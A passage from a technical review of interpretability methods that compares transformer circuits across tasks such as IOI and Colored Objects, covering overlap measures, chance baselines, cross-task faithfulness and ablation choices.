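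The controls suggest that two tasks don't automatically overlap as much as IOI and Colored Objects do. However, about half the components in each control circuit are MLP blocks, which the search for the two main circuits left out, so the control percentages need recalculating before a direct comparison with the 78%.

### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

The two circuits suggested why the model did poorly on colours. It always narrowed the answer to three candidates but often copied the wrong one, a kind of mistake that the inhibition heads prevent in IOI. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if these heads behaved the same way in Colored Objects.

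They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend from the end of the prompt to the two wrong colours ("black" and "yellow" in the pencil example), with half the attention on each. The rest of the model computed as usual.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
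| All four | 93.7% |

Changing all four heads corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers and introduced no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence on its own. The researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours, so the intervention gave the model information it had failed to compute. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours would help even if the tasks shared nothing else. Inhibition head 12.3 also has a small direct effect on the logits. For this reason, Merullo and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that better accuracy does not conclusively show that the model has recovered the copying process from IOI.

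The better evidence comes from the mover heads, which the researchers did not alter. If the inhibition heads influence the mover heads as they do in IOI, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend to those colours less.

The mover heads shifted in this way. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, by 2.7% on average. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads that the researchers had not altered, the increase in this contribution correlated at 0.69 with the head's original direct effect on the logits, so the gains came mostly from heads that were already copying. Attention to the wrong colours fell measurably even on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, so the drop was not just a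 by-product of wrong answers becoming right.

This is stronger evidence of shared function than the count of 25 heads, because the researchers used the IOI circuit to correctly predict how one group of heads would respond to another in a different task. The repair also showed that the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads works in both tasks. The count doesn't reflect this, because the inhibition heads are among the seven that the circuits do not share.

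*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also interprets these interventions as evidence of shared computational steps. It adds that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Its experiments compare two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and it notes that such a comparison cannot show whether the tasks share the reasoning or only the processing of the answer. The same question applies to IOI and Colored Objects, because both end by copying a word and the mover heads are part of their overlap.

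### What the repair leaves open

Without the intervention, the inhibition heads did not help the model name colours. The repair therefore shows that the mover heads can respond to inhibition in Colored Objects, but not that the model normally solves the task this way. It also does not test the other shared step, in which the duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads come too early in the model to suppress the wrong colours. The heads need information about which object the question is about, and the content gatherers may not have finished supplying it. This is plausible because inhibition head 12.3 is in the same layer as content gatherer 12.15, so it cannot read that head's output. If the explanation is right, a deeper model might use inhibition for colours without intervention, because it could have inhibition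 heads in later layers too.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) provides better evidence that inhibition heads can work unaided on a task other than IOI. GPT-2 small was given a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to supply the missing one. The inhibition heads were highly active and attended to the objects that appeared in both lists. Setting part of these heads' output according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers had designed the task to activate the inhibition heads, so it doesn't show how often the model uses them. On ordinary web text, these heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a word should not be repeated. This may be another reason they were unhelpful in Colored Objects, where the wrong colours are not repeated in the list.

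More recent work by Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, suggests that a connection between two heads can also change with the task. They gave models the same facts about which of three points are linked and changed only the question, asking either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether A links directly to C. They then nudged the output of one head and measured how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question raised one head's influence on a later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their units, and changed the same head's influence on another head from −0.0145 to 0.001.

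In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact from the one the instruction named. With the prompt unchanged, the same heads responded to different facts and influenced later heads differently. A shared edge can therefore have a different effect in each task. The repair in GPT-2 Medium partly addresses this problem by showing that inhibition pushes the mover heads' attention in the expected direction, but the strength of the effect could still differ between the tasks.

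### The same tasks in larger models

Merullo and colleagues repeated the first round of patching, from the heads to the logits, in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Large, IOI and Colored Objects shared five of the ten heads with the largest effects in each task, and all five were mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks shared none of their top ten.

Most of the important heads in both larger models were still mover heads. Of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads in both IOI and Colored Objects, and one acted as a negative mover head in both. The researchers reason that a larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks are less likely to rely on the same ones.

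The lack of overlap in GPT-2 XL is partly due to the top-ten cutoff. Those five heads perform the same role on Colored Objects but have too little effect there to make the list. The check also covers only the last step of each circuit, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same heads to detect the repeated word in both tasks.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in CodeLlama-13B and tested it more directly. Their prompts describe the contents of several boxes, add an object with an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then ask what a box contains. They used path patching to find one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects added later. Each circuit has four groups of heads. The two circuits share a fair number of the heads that copy the object to the output,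 but very few of the early heads that link each object to its box.

Tang and colleagues compared what the groups do by patching activations from one circuit into the other, one group at a time. The early groups were the most interchangeable of the four even though they shared few heads, so the model can perform the same function with different heads.

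## Overlap measures and what chance alone would give

Merullo and colleagues reported a 78% overlap between the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects, and a 22% overlap between those for Greater-Than and Colored Objects. The 78% is a share of all the heads in either circuit, while the 22% is a share of the heads in the Greater-Than circuit alone. To interpret an overlap figure, we need to know its formula and how large it would be for two circuits drawn at random.

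### Three formulas

For two circuits A and B, let |A| be the number of elements in A, |A ∩ B| the number in both circuits and |A ∪ B| the number in either. Then

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

recall of A = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| ÷ (size of the smaller circuit)

Suppose circuit A has 5 heads, circuit B has 50, and B contains all of A. The Jaccard overlap is only 0.1, even though B includes everything in A. The overlap coefficient is 1, but B may contain A only because B is large. In a model with 100 heads, a random set of 50 would include half of A on average. Recall is 1 if we divide the number of shared heads by the size of A and 0.1 if we divide by the size of B, so a recall figure means little unless we know which circuit is the denominator. Hanna and colleagues found that their hypernymy circuit covered much of several other circuits because it was so large.

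When two circuits are the same size, recall is the same in both directions and equals the overlap coefficient. If this value is f, the Jaccard overlap is f ÷ (2 − f). For example, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares the edges through which low and high anchor numbers influence a model's answer. Each circuit contains the top 5% of edges, and roughly two thirds of each circuit's edges are also in the other, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5.

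### The GPT-2 Medium counts

The two main circuits in GPT-2 Medium are reported to share 25 heads, with four others found only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, so they must have 29 and 28 heads respectively. The table compares the Colored Objects circuit with the other three. We assume that its 28 heads include all the shared heads reported for the two control tasks.

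| Compared with Colored Objects (28 heads) | Size | Shared | Jaccard overlap | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, heads only | 29 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Greater-Than, all components | 18 | 4 | 4/42 = 0.10 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, heads only | 9 | 4 | 4/33 = 0.12 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| World Capitals, all components | 16 | 4 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| World Capitals, heads only | 7 | 4 | 4/31 = 0.13 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

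For the control tasks, the overlap coefficient equals the recall of the control circuit. The heads-only rows are the fair comparison because the two main circuits contain no MLP blocks.

IOI then scores 0.78 and Greater-Than 0.12 by Jaccard overlap, or 0.89 and 0.44 by overlap coefficient. The Jaccard figures exaggerate the difference, since a circuit of nine heads can't have a Jaccard overlap above 0.32 (9/28) with one of 28. The overlap coefficient is unstable for such small circuits, because adding one or two heads can change it noticeably. Merullo and colleagues mention two more mover heads, 15.14 and 17.4, that contribute less to World Capitals. Counting them would raise that task's coefficient from 0.57 to 0.67 (6/9).

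### What random circuits would share

If we draw two circuits at random from a model with N heads, one of a heads and one of b heads, they share a × b ÷ N heads on average. For circuits of 29 and 28 heads among 384, this is about 2.1 heads, or a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.04.

The hypergeometric test gives the probability that random circuits would share at least as many heads as the real ones. The probability of sharing exactly k is

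C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) ÷ C(N, a)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up from the observed overlap to the largest possible one gives the p-value. Hanna and colleagues apply the test to both nodes and edges, and count an overlap as significant if p is below 0.01.

For IOI and Colored Objects, the probability of getting at least as much overlap by chance is below 10⁻³⁰. The overlaps for the control tasks are also statistically significant. Random circuits would share 0.66 heads on average for Greater-Than and 0.51 for World Capitals, and the chance of sharing four or more is about 0.002 for Greater-Than and 0.0007 for World Capitals. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of how much two tasks share.

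Dividing the overlap by its chance level doesn't solve this, because the ratio depends on the size of the model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a study of sycophancy and lying, sets the circuit size to about √N, where N is the number of heads, so that two random circuits share about one head. In a model with 208 heads, two circuits of 15 heads shared 13, or 12 times chance. In a model with 5,120 heads, two circuits of 72 shared 57, or 56 times chance, even though the shared fraction was lower (0.79 versus 0.87). Pandey therefore reports the fraction as well. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter ratio, dividing the observed overlap by the 99th percentile of overlaps in random permutations.

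### Heads that cluster in certain layers

The hypergeometric test assumes that every head is equally likely to be in a circuit, but important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. Mover heads, for example, are mostly in later layers.

Suppose two tasks each use 12 heads in GPT-2 Medium, four in each of the same three layers. Each layer has 16 heads, so if each task's four heads were picked at random within each layer, the tasks would share an average of 4 × 4 ÷ 16 = 1 head per layer, or three in total. The standard hypergeometric test assumes the heads are drawn from all 384 in the model, regardless of layer, which gives an expected overlap of only 12 × 12 ÷ 384 = 0.375. Under that assumption, an overlap of three has a p-value of about 0.004, even though it is the average overlap for heads picked at random within those three layers.

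A layer-stratified permutation test corrects for this:

1. Shuffle the labels of the heads within each layer, so that each circuit keeps the same number of heads in every layer.
2. Count how many heads the shuffled circuits share.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the overlap is at least as large as the real one.

Pandey ran 10,000 shuffles for each of eight models, and p was below 0.0001 in all of them.

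Clustering can't explain the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects. Two random circuits confined to the same six layers would share only about 8.5 heads, far fewer than the 25 these circuits share. The World Capitals result is less secure, because all seven of its heads are in layers 14 to 21, which also contain many of the Colored Objects mover heads.

The same problem arises with types of component. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits that each contain 23 of them must share at least 20, but the expected overlap is only 2.3 if all 234 components are treated alike. A permutation test should therefore also shuffle heads and MLP blocks separately. Similarly, when Li and Subramani ablate random components as a control, they match the circuit's size and mix of component types. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses random heads that match the number in each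 layer.

For individual weights, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a random baseline that accounts for importance. It picks a weight matrix with probability proportional to the matrix's total score, then picks a random position within it.

However, a layer-stratified test can't show whether the heads two tasks share are ones that nearly every task uses. Checking this requires a comparison with unrelated tasks. In Pandey's study, unrelated tasks still overlapped at four to seven times the chance level.

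### Nodes, edges and circuit size

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. The Jaccard overlap between nodes was at least about 0.25 for every pair of circuits, but the overlap between edges was often only 0.05 to 0.15. One reason is that two circuits can share an edge only if they share the nodes at both ends. If half of a circuit's nodes are also in the other circuit, and its edges are spread evenly, only about a quarter of its edges connect two shared nodes, and the other circuit may not include all of those edges.

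The chance levels also differ between nodes and edges. Suppose each circuit has 300 edges, which connect 60 of the 156 components in GPT-2 small. Random sets of these sizes would share about 23 components and 3 edges, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.24 for nodes and 0.005 for edges. A node overlap of 0.25 would then be close to chance, while an edge overlap of 0.05 would be ten times the chance level.

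The hypergeometric test is also too easy to pass for edges, because a greedy search selects edges clustered around a few nodes. Two circuits that both include one of these nodes tend to share more edges than random sets would.

Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share s of the model's elements, their Jaccard overlap is about s ÷ (2 − s). This is 0.005 when s is 1%, 0.05 when it is 10%, 0.18 when it is 30%, and 1 when both circuits contain the whole model.

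Real circuits don't always follow this pattern. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the most important neurons for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. It divides the number of neurons in all three circuits by the number in at least one. For all four arithmetic operations, this ratio rises and then falls as the circuits grow. The paper's interpretation is that the formats share a small core of neurons, and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. The rise and fall can't be seen at a single cutoff, so it helps to plot overlap across a range of circuit sizes.

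### Taking importance into account

A simple count can mislead because it gives an essential edge the same weight as a borderline one. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides an example, although it compares two models on one task instead of two tasks in one model. The second model had further training to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In one such pair, the circuits for IOI had an edge overlap of only 0.193, but ablating the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen non-shared edges left it at 92.4%.

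Weighted Jaccard overlap replaces the count with importance scores. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) uses it to compare circuits for different reasoning patterns. For each element, take the smaller and the larger of its two scores, then divide the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Head | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
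| H1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| H2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Task A shares H1 and H2 with each of the other tasks, so its ordinary Jaccard overlap with each is 2/4, or 0.5. The weighted overlap is 0.9 ÷ 1.1 = 0.82 with task B and 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.25 with task C.

Both tasks' scores should add up to the same total. Otherwise, if one task's scores were all twice as large as the other's, the weighted overlap would be 0.5 even though the same heads mattered in the same proportions. Negative scores are also a problem, because using absolute values would count a head as shared even if it helps one task and hurts the other.

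Hanna and colleagues suggest a different measure, weighted graph edit distance. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, and the weighting would make changes to important edges count for more. They did not test the measure, and they note that it would require researchers to publish the score of every edge in their circuits.

Rank-based measures avoid the problem of scale, but a correlation over all heads can depend too much on unimportant ones. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), about 90% of heads had scores near zero, so their order was mostly noise. The paper therefore uses rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. If A(d) is the share of the top d heads that two rankings have in common,

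rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight declines. With p = 0.9, swapping the top two heads in one of two identical rankings lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.9. Swapping the heads ranked 50th and 51st lowers it by less than 0.001. However, ranks don't show whether the first head matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

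De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that a weighted measure can also work on individual prompts. They studied 13 models that solved most sums written in digits but did much worse when the same sums were written in words. For each format, they took the top 1% of MLP neurons as the circuit. The average Jaccard overlap with the circuit for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 by chance. Median accuracy followed the same order, at 36.4%, 17.9% and 6.8%.

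Their second measure, loading, adds up the scores that the neurons in the digit circuit receive on one problem written in words. It includes neurons that narrowly miss the top 1% for the verbal format, which Jaccard overlap would ignore. Unlike Jaccard overlap, it is also directional, because the digit circuit is the fixed reference. Correctly solved problems had significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The models almost always got the answer wrong when loading was low, and did better but still often failed when it was high.

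In Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted whether an answer was right about as well as the model's uncertainty over the next token did on English problems, but much less well on Spanish ones. Loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, while uncertainty accounted for 11.9% and 20.4%.

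## Testing one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. We run the model on task A with only task B's circuit intact and measure how much of its performance on A remains. Overlap measures, by contrast, compare the two circuits' lists of parts.

### How the test works

The test requires a list of the edges in task B's circuit, and pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for task A.

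1. Run the full model on task A's clean prompts and record its average score, b.
2. Run it on task A's corrupted prompts, record the average score, b′, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompts again. Edges in B's circuit work as usual, and every other edge carries its stored corrupted activation. Record the average score, m.
4. Compute faithfulness with the same formula as before, (m − b′) ÷ (b − b′).

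The result is 1 if B's circuit does as well on task A as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. If A and B are the same task, this is ordinary faithfulness.

The test takes only the choice of edges from task B. As *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* points out, both the clean and the corrupted run use task A's prompts, so no activation from task B enters the model. An edge can therefore contribute to a high score even if it carries a name in one task and a position in the other.

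For example, the Capital–Country task asks GPT-2 small to complete "Tirana, the capital of", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. The score is the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil". Hanna and colleagues report averages of 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. Suppose we test another task's circuit and get an average logit difference of 0. Its faithfulness is

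(0 + 6.72) ÷ (6.12 + 6.72) = 0.52.

The model has no preference between the two countries, but its faithfulness is above one half because the corrupted prompts make the full model strongly prefer the wrong country. In indirect object identification (IOI), where the corrupted score is close to zero, a logit difference of 0 gives a faithfulness of about −0.01. The same faithfulness can therefore mean different things in different tasks.

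Researchers often divide the result by the faithfulness of task A's own circuit. If that circuit scores 0.85, the 0.52 becomes 0.62.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts transfer by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. For each task, they used the smallest circuit that met their 85% faithfulness target.

Their six original tasks might not have included any pair whose circuits worked on each other, which would have left the question unanswered, so they added three tasks that they expected to resemble existing ones. Two are versions of greater-than, one with prices ("The ring's price ranges from $ 1741 to $17") and one with a sequence of numbers. The third reverses Capital–Country, so the model has to name a country's capital.

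| Pair of tasks | Node overlap (Jaccard) | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than with prices and with sequences | 0.64 | High in both directions |
| Hypernymy and Capital–Country | 0.58 | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on Capital–Country, 0.2 for the reverse |
| Most other pairs | Usually lower | Near zero |

Across all pairs, faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Node overlap alone accounted for 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap did not raise that figure.

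Hanna and colleagues nevertheless advise against using overlap to predict faithfulness. Much of the correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which rarely work on each other's tasks, and identical circuits, which always do. The prediction fails at moderate overlap. Hypernymy and Capital–Country have a single overlap figure but very different faithfulness scores when each circuit is tested on the other task, so overlap alone cannot predict both scores.

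Recall can differ between the two directions, but it did not solve the problem because it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as hypernymy and greater-than.

The scores are relative to each task's own circuit, so if the Capital–Country circuit has a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1, a score of 0.61 corresponds to an average logit difference of only about −0.1 to 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. The hypernymy circuit therefore removes most of the preference for the wrong country that the corrupted prompts cause, but it creates at most a modest preference for the right one.

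### Why transfer can work in only one direction

The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and Hanna and colleagues think this is probably why it also does moderately well on subject–verb agreement and gender bias. A larger circuit leaves fewer edges to corrupt. At the extreme, a circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task. If task B's circuit contains all the edges in task A's circuit plus many others, it will usually work on A, but A's circuit may lack edges needed for B.

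Differences in circuit size can produce this asymmetry even when the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words in five Pythia models, using words that were rarer or more common in the training data. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words achieved 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words achieved only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

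*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* found that Qwen3-8B's circuits for writing out a formula in words did worse on other tasks when the paper chose the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness target, rather than the top 2.5% of edges for every task. The fixed-size circuits had probably included edges that the original task didn't need.

A single edge missing from the circuit can also determine the result. An edge in the circuit carries what its sender computes in the third run, which may differ from what the sender computed in the clean run. If the sender receives a corrupted input, it passes a corrupted signal along all its edges, including those in the circuit.

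In the toy network from earlier, where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its own, faithfulness depends heavily on which edge a circuit leaves out. The network has six edges, and its output is 12 on the clean input of 1 and 0 on the corrupted input of 0. A circuit missing only the edge from the input straight to the output produces 11, for a faithfulness of 0.92. If the circuit instead leaves out only the edge from the input to f₀, then f₀ outputs 0, f₁ receives 1 instead of 3, and the final output is 2, for a faithfulness of 0.17.

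In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to the first MLP block (MLP 0) is often essential in this way. If a circuit for subject–verb agreement lacks it, MLP 0 receives "key" from the corrupted prompt instead of "keys", and every later component that reads MLP 0's output gets information about the wrong word. EAP scores this edge too low. Hanna and colleagues think this is why the EAP circuit had poor faithfulness at around 250 edges, even though it overlapped more with the circuit found by real patching than the EAP-IG circuit did.

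If task B's circuit fails on task A, it makes sense to add the edge from the input to MLP 0 and rerun the test. If the score rises sharply, the failure was not good evidence that the two tasks use different computations.

### Scores above 1, below 0 and close to the baseline

Faithfulness is not a percentage of anything that has to stay between 0 and 100. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it does worse than the model on corrupted prompts. Both occur in the results of *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, which lists scores before and after dividing by the faithfulness of the tested task's own circuit. Three of its comparisons show how much this step can change the picture:

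| Model | Circuit | Tested on | Score | Own circuit's score | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Hypernymy | Order of operations | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gendered pronouns | Subject–verb agreement | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Order of operations | Subject–verb agreement | −0.21 | 1.09 | −0.19 |

In the first row, the hypernymy circuit and the arithmetic task's own circuit each recover only about a quarter of the model's performance on arithmetic. The hypernymy circuit does slightly better, but the ratio of 1.08 mostly reflects a failure to find a good circuit for arithmetic. In the second row, the pronoun circuit almost exactly reproduces the full model's preference for the right verb, but dividing by 1.60 makes the transfer look mediocre. A table of cross-task scores should therefore include the scores before division.

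A small gap between the clean and corrupted scores also makes faithfulness unstable. Hypernymy and greater-than are both scored by a difference in probability, and in GPT-2 small the gap is 0.28 for hypernymy and 1.27 for greater-than. A change of 0.03 in the circuit's score would change faithfulness by 0.11 in hypernymy but only 0.02 in greater-than.

Wu and colleagues found that the gap can be close to zero on individual prompts, so it matters whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the circuit recovers 3 of a gap of 4 on one prompt, and 0.3 on another prompt where the gap is only 0.1. Dividing first gives scores of 0.75 and 3, which average 1.88. Averaging first gives 1.65 ÷ 2.05 = 0.80. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they computed a percentage for each prompt, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of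 percent.

A circuit with a good average score can also fail on many prompts. The middle half of the IOI circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The IOI circuit and one for completing Python documentation behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. If a circuit is unreliable on its own task, its failure on another task is hard to interpret.

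A lenient metric can overstate how well a circuit transfers to another task. In the order-of-operations task, the model must identify the first term to calculate in a formula such as 6 + 2 * 5. The main experiments in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* score only the first token of the answer, so a circuit does well if it favours "2" over "6". When the researchers scored the whole answer, "2 * 5", in Qwen3-8B, most of the circuits for linguistic tasks did worse.

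### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues identified six choices a researcher has to make in an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace their activations with, and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues had tested the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with average outputs, taking token positions into account. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Here the percentage is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, which is almost the same as faithfulness in IOI because the corrupted score is close to zero. Miller and colleagues then varied the test without changing the circuit:

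| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well above 100% when token positions are separate |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the averages over more prompts | Higher |

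Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues note that if Wang and colleagues had used one of these tests, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have included different edges.

The type of ablation also determines what counts as complete failure. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the relevant activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations carried information about the wrong sport. The circuit that earlier researchers found also scored 0% with this second kind of ablation, although they were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to have a full circuit.

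A tiny transformer compiled from a known program shows why there may be no single right score. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name the model outputs.

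When we test B's circuit on task A with resample ablation, the rest of the model still supplies whatever A's clean and corrupted prompts have in common, so B's circuit doesn't have to. A high score means that B's edges can supply the information that distinguishes the clean prompts from the corrupted ones.

Later work has not settled on one type of ablation. Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation to give results similar to patching. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, while mean ablation produced far more complete circuits.

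*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured transfer with three types of ablation. The researchers started with the edges shared by the circuits for all word frequencies, added the edges found for only one frequency, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b with resample ablation, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that frequency and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. With mean ablation, the gains were 0.141 and 0.093, and only 66% transferred, although this difference was not statistically significant. With zero ablation, the model barely worked and the added edges made almost no difference.

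The same study criticises tests that keep every connection leaving a component if at least one of them is in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 0.12 when the researchers kept only the connections common to all the circuits. It rose by 0.85 when they also kept every other connection leaving the same components. A cross-task test on whole heads could therefore succeed because of connections that B's circuit does not contain.

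This differs from the IOI result, where testing edges gave a higher score than testing nodes, probably because the extra connections can help or hurt. Either way, a circuit that consists of edges should be tested at the edge level, as both studies recommend.

### Faithful circuits that leave things out

A circuit can be faithful and still lack components that the model normally uses. Leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI, raises the faithfulness score and can hide other omissions. If the model uses one head that lowers faithfulness by 0.3 and another that raises it by 0.3, a circuit without either could score 1.

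Completeness measures whether a circuit is missing anything important. To test it, we ablate the circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task, so a lower score means a more complete circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task. If ablating the circuit leaves 40% of the model's performance, the circuit's completeness is 0.4, and the model must have other components that can help with the task, such as backup heads.

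However, removing only the circuit may not reveal every component it lacks, because a suppressing head outside it may have little effect once the main heads are gone. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, removing parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Hanna and colleagues say that this test takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear how to choose the parts to remove. They expect circuits that are both faithful and complete to be nearly unique, whereas many different circuits can be equally faithful.

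Methods that do well on faithfulness can do less well when we ablate the circuits they find. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, which searches for heads whose removal does the most damage, with one that optimises faithfulness. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the faithfulness-optimising method had the higher faithfulness in eight, but in 12, removing its circuits did less damage than removing theirs.

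Incomplete circuits can make two tasks appear to share less or more computation than they do. Two tasks may share a head that suppresses wrong answers, but if both circuits omit it, neither overlap nor cross-task faithfulness will reveal it. B's circuit may also score close to 1 on task A because it lacks both one of A's helpful heads and one of its suppressing heads, even though the full model uses both.

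### What success and failure show

If B's circuit succeeds on task A, its edges are sufficient for A under the chosen ablation. The full model may still use other edges for A, and the edges in B's circuit may play different roles in the two tasks. If the circuit fails, it lacks something necessary for A, which could be a single edge or most of the computation.

Testing A's circuit on task B, and B's circuit on task A, helps separate these cases. If both circuits succeed, one is less likely to contain the other, especially if they are small and similar in size. If only the larger circuit succeeds, comparing the two again at equal size can show whether its extra edges were responsible. If both fail, that is not strong evidence of separate computations if both circuits lack the same essential edge, such as the one into MLP 0.

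Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether size alone explains its success. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and all the real circuits did better. This test is easy to pass, because randomly chosen edges seldom form complete paths from input to output. A stricter version would use random circuits that connect to the input and output and have the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Even then, B's circuit could succeed because of edges that almost every task needs, so we also have to test circuits from unrelated tasks.

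Random components can also do well if the test only measures whether the components kept are sufficient for the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, kept selected heads in a Llama model with about a billion parameters and set the others to zero. Randomly chosen heads preserved accuracy almost as well as the circuit did, but removing them from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. It is therefore useful to ablate B's circuit as well and see whether performance on A falls.

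Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a measure of specificity. They take the share of performance that the model loses on the circuit's own task, capped at 1, and subtract the average loss on other tasks, counting improvements as 0. If ablating a circuit removes 90% of performance on its own task and an average of 30% on the others, the score is 0.6. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing circuits found with one version of EAP-IG did about as much damage as removing those found with the best methods on four of five tasks, but the specificity score was negative on three. The highest-ranked heads were often the same for different tasks, so removing them damaged other tasks too.

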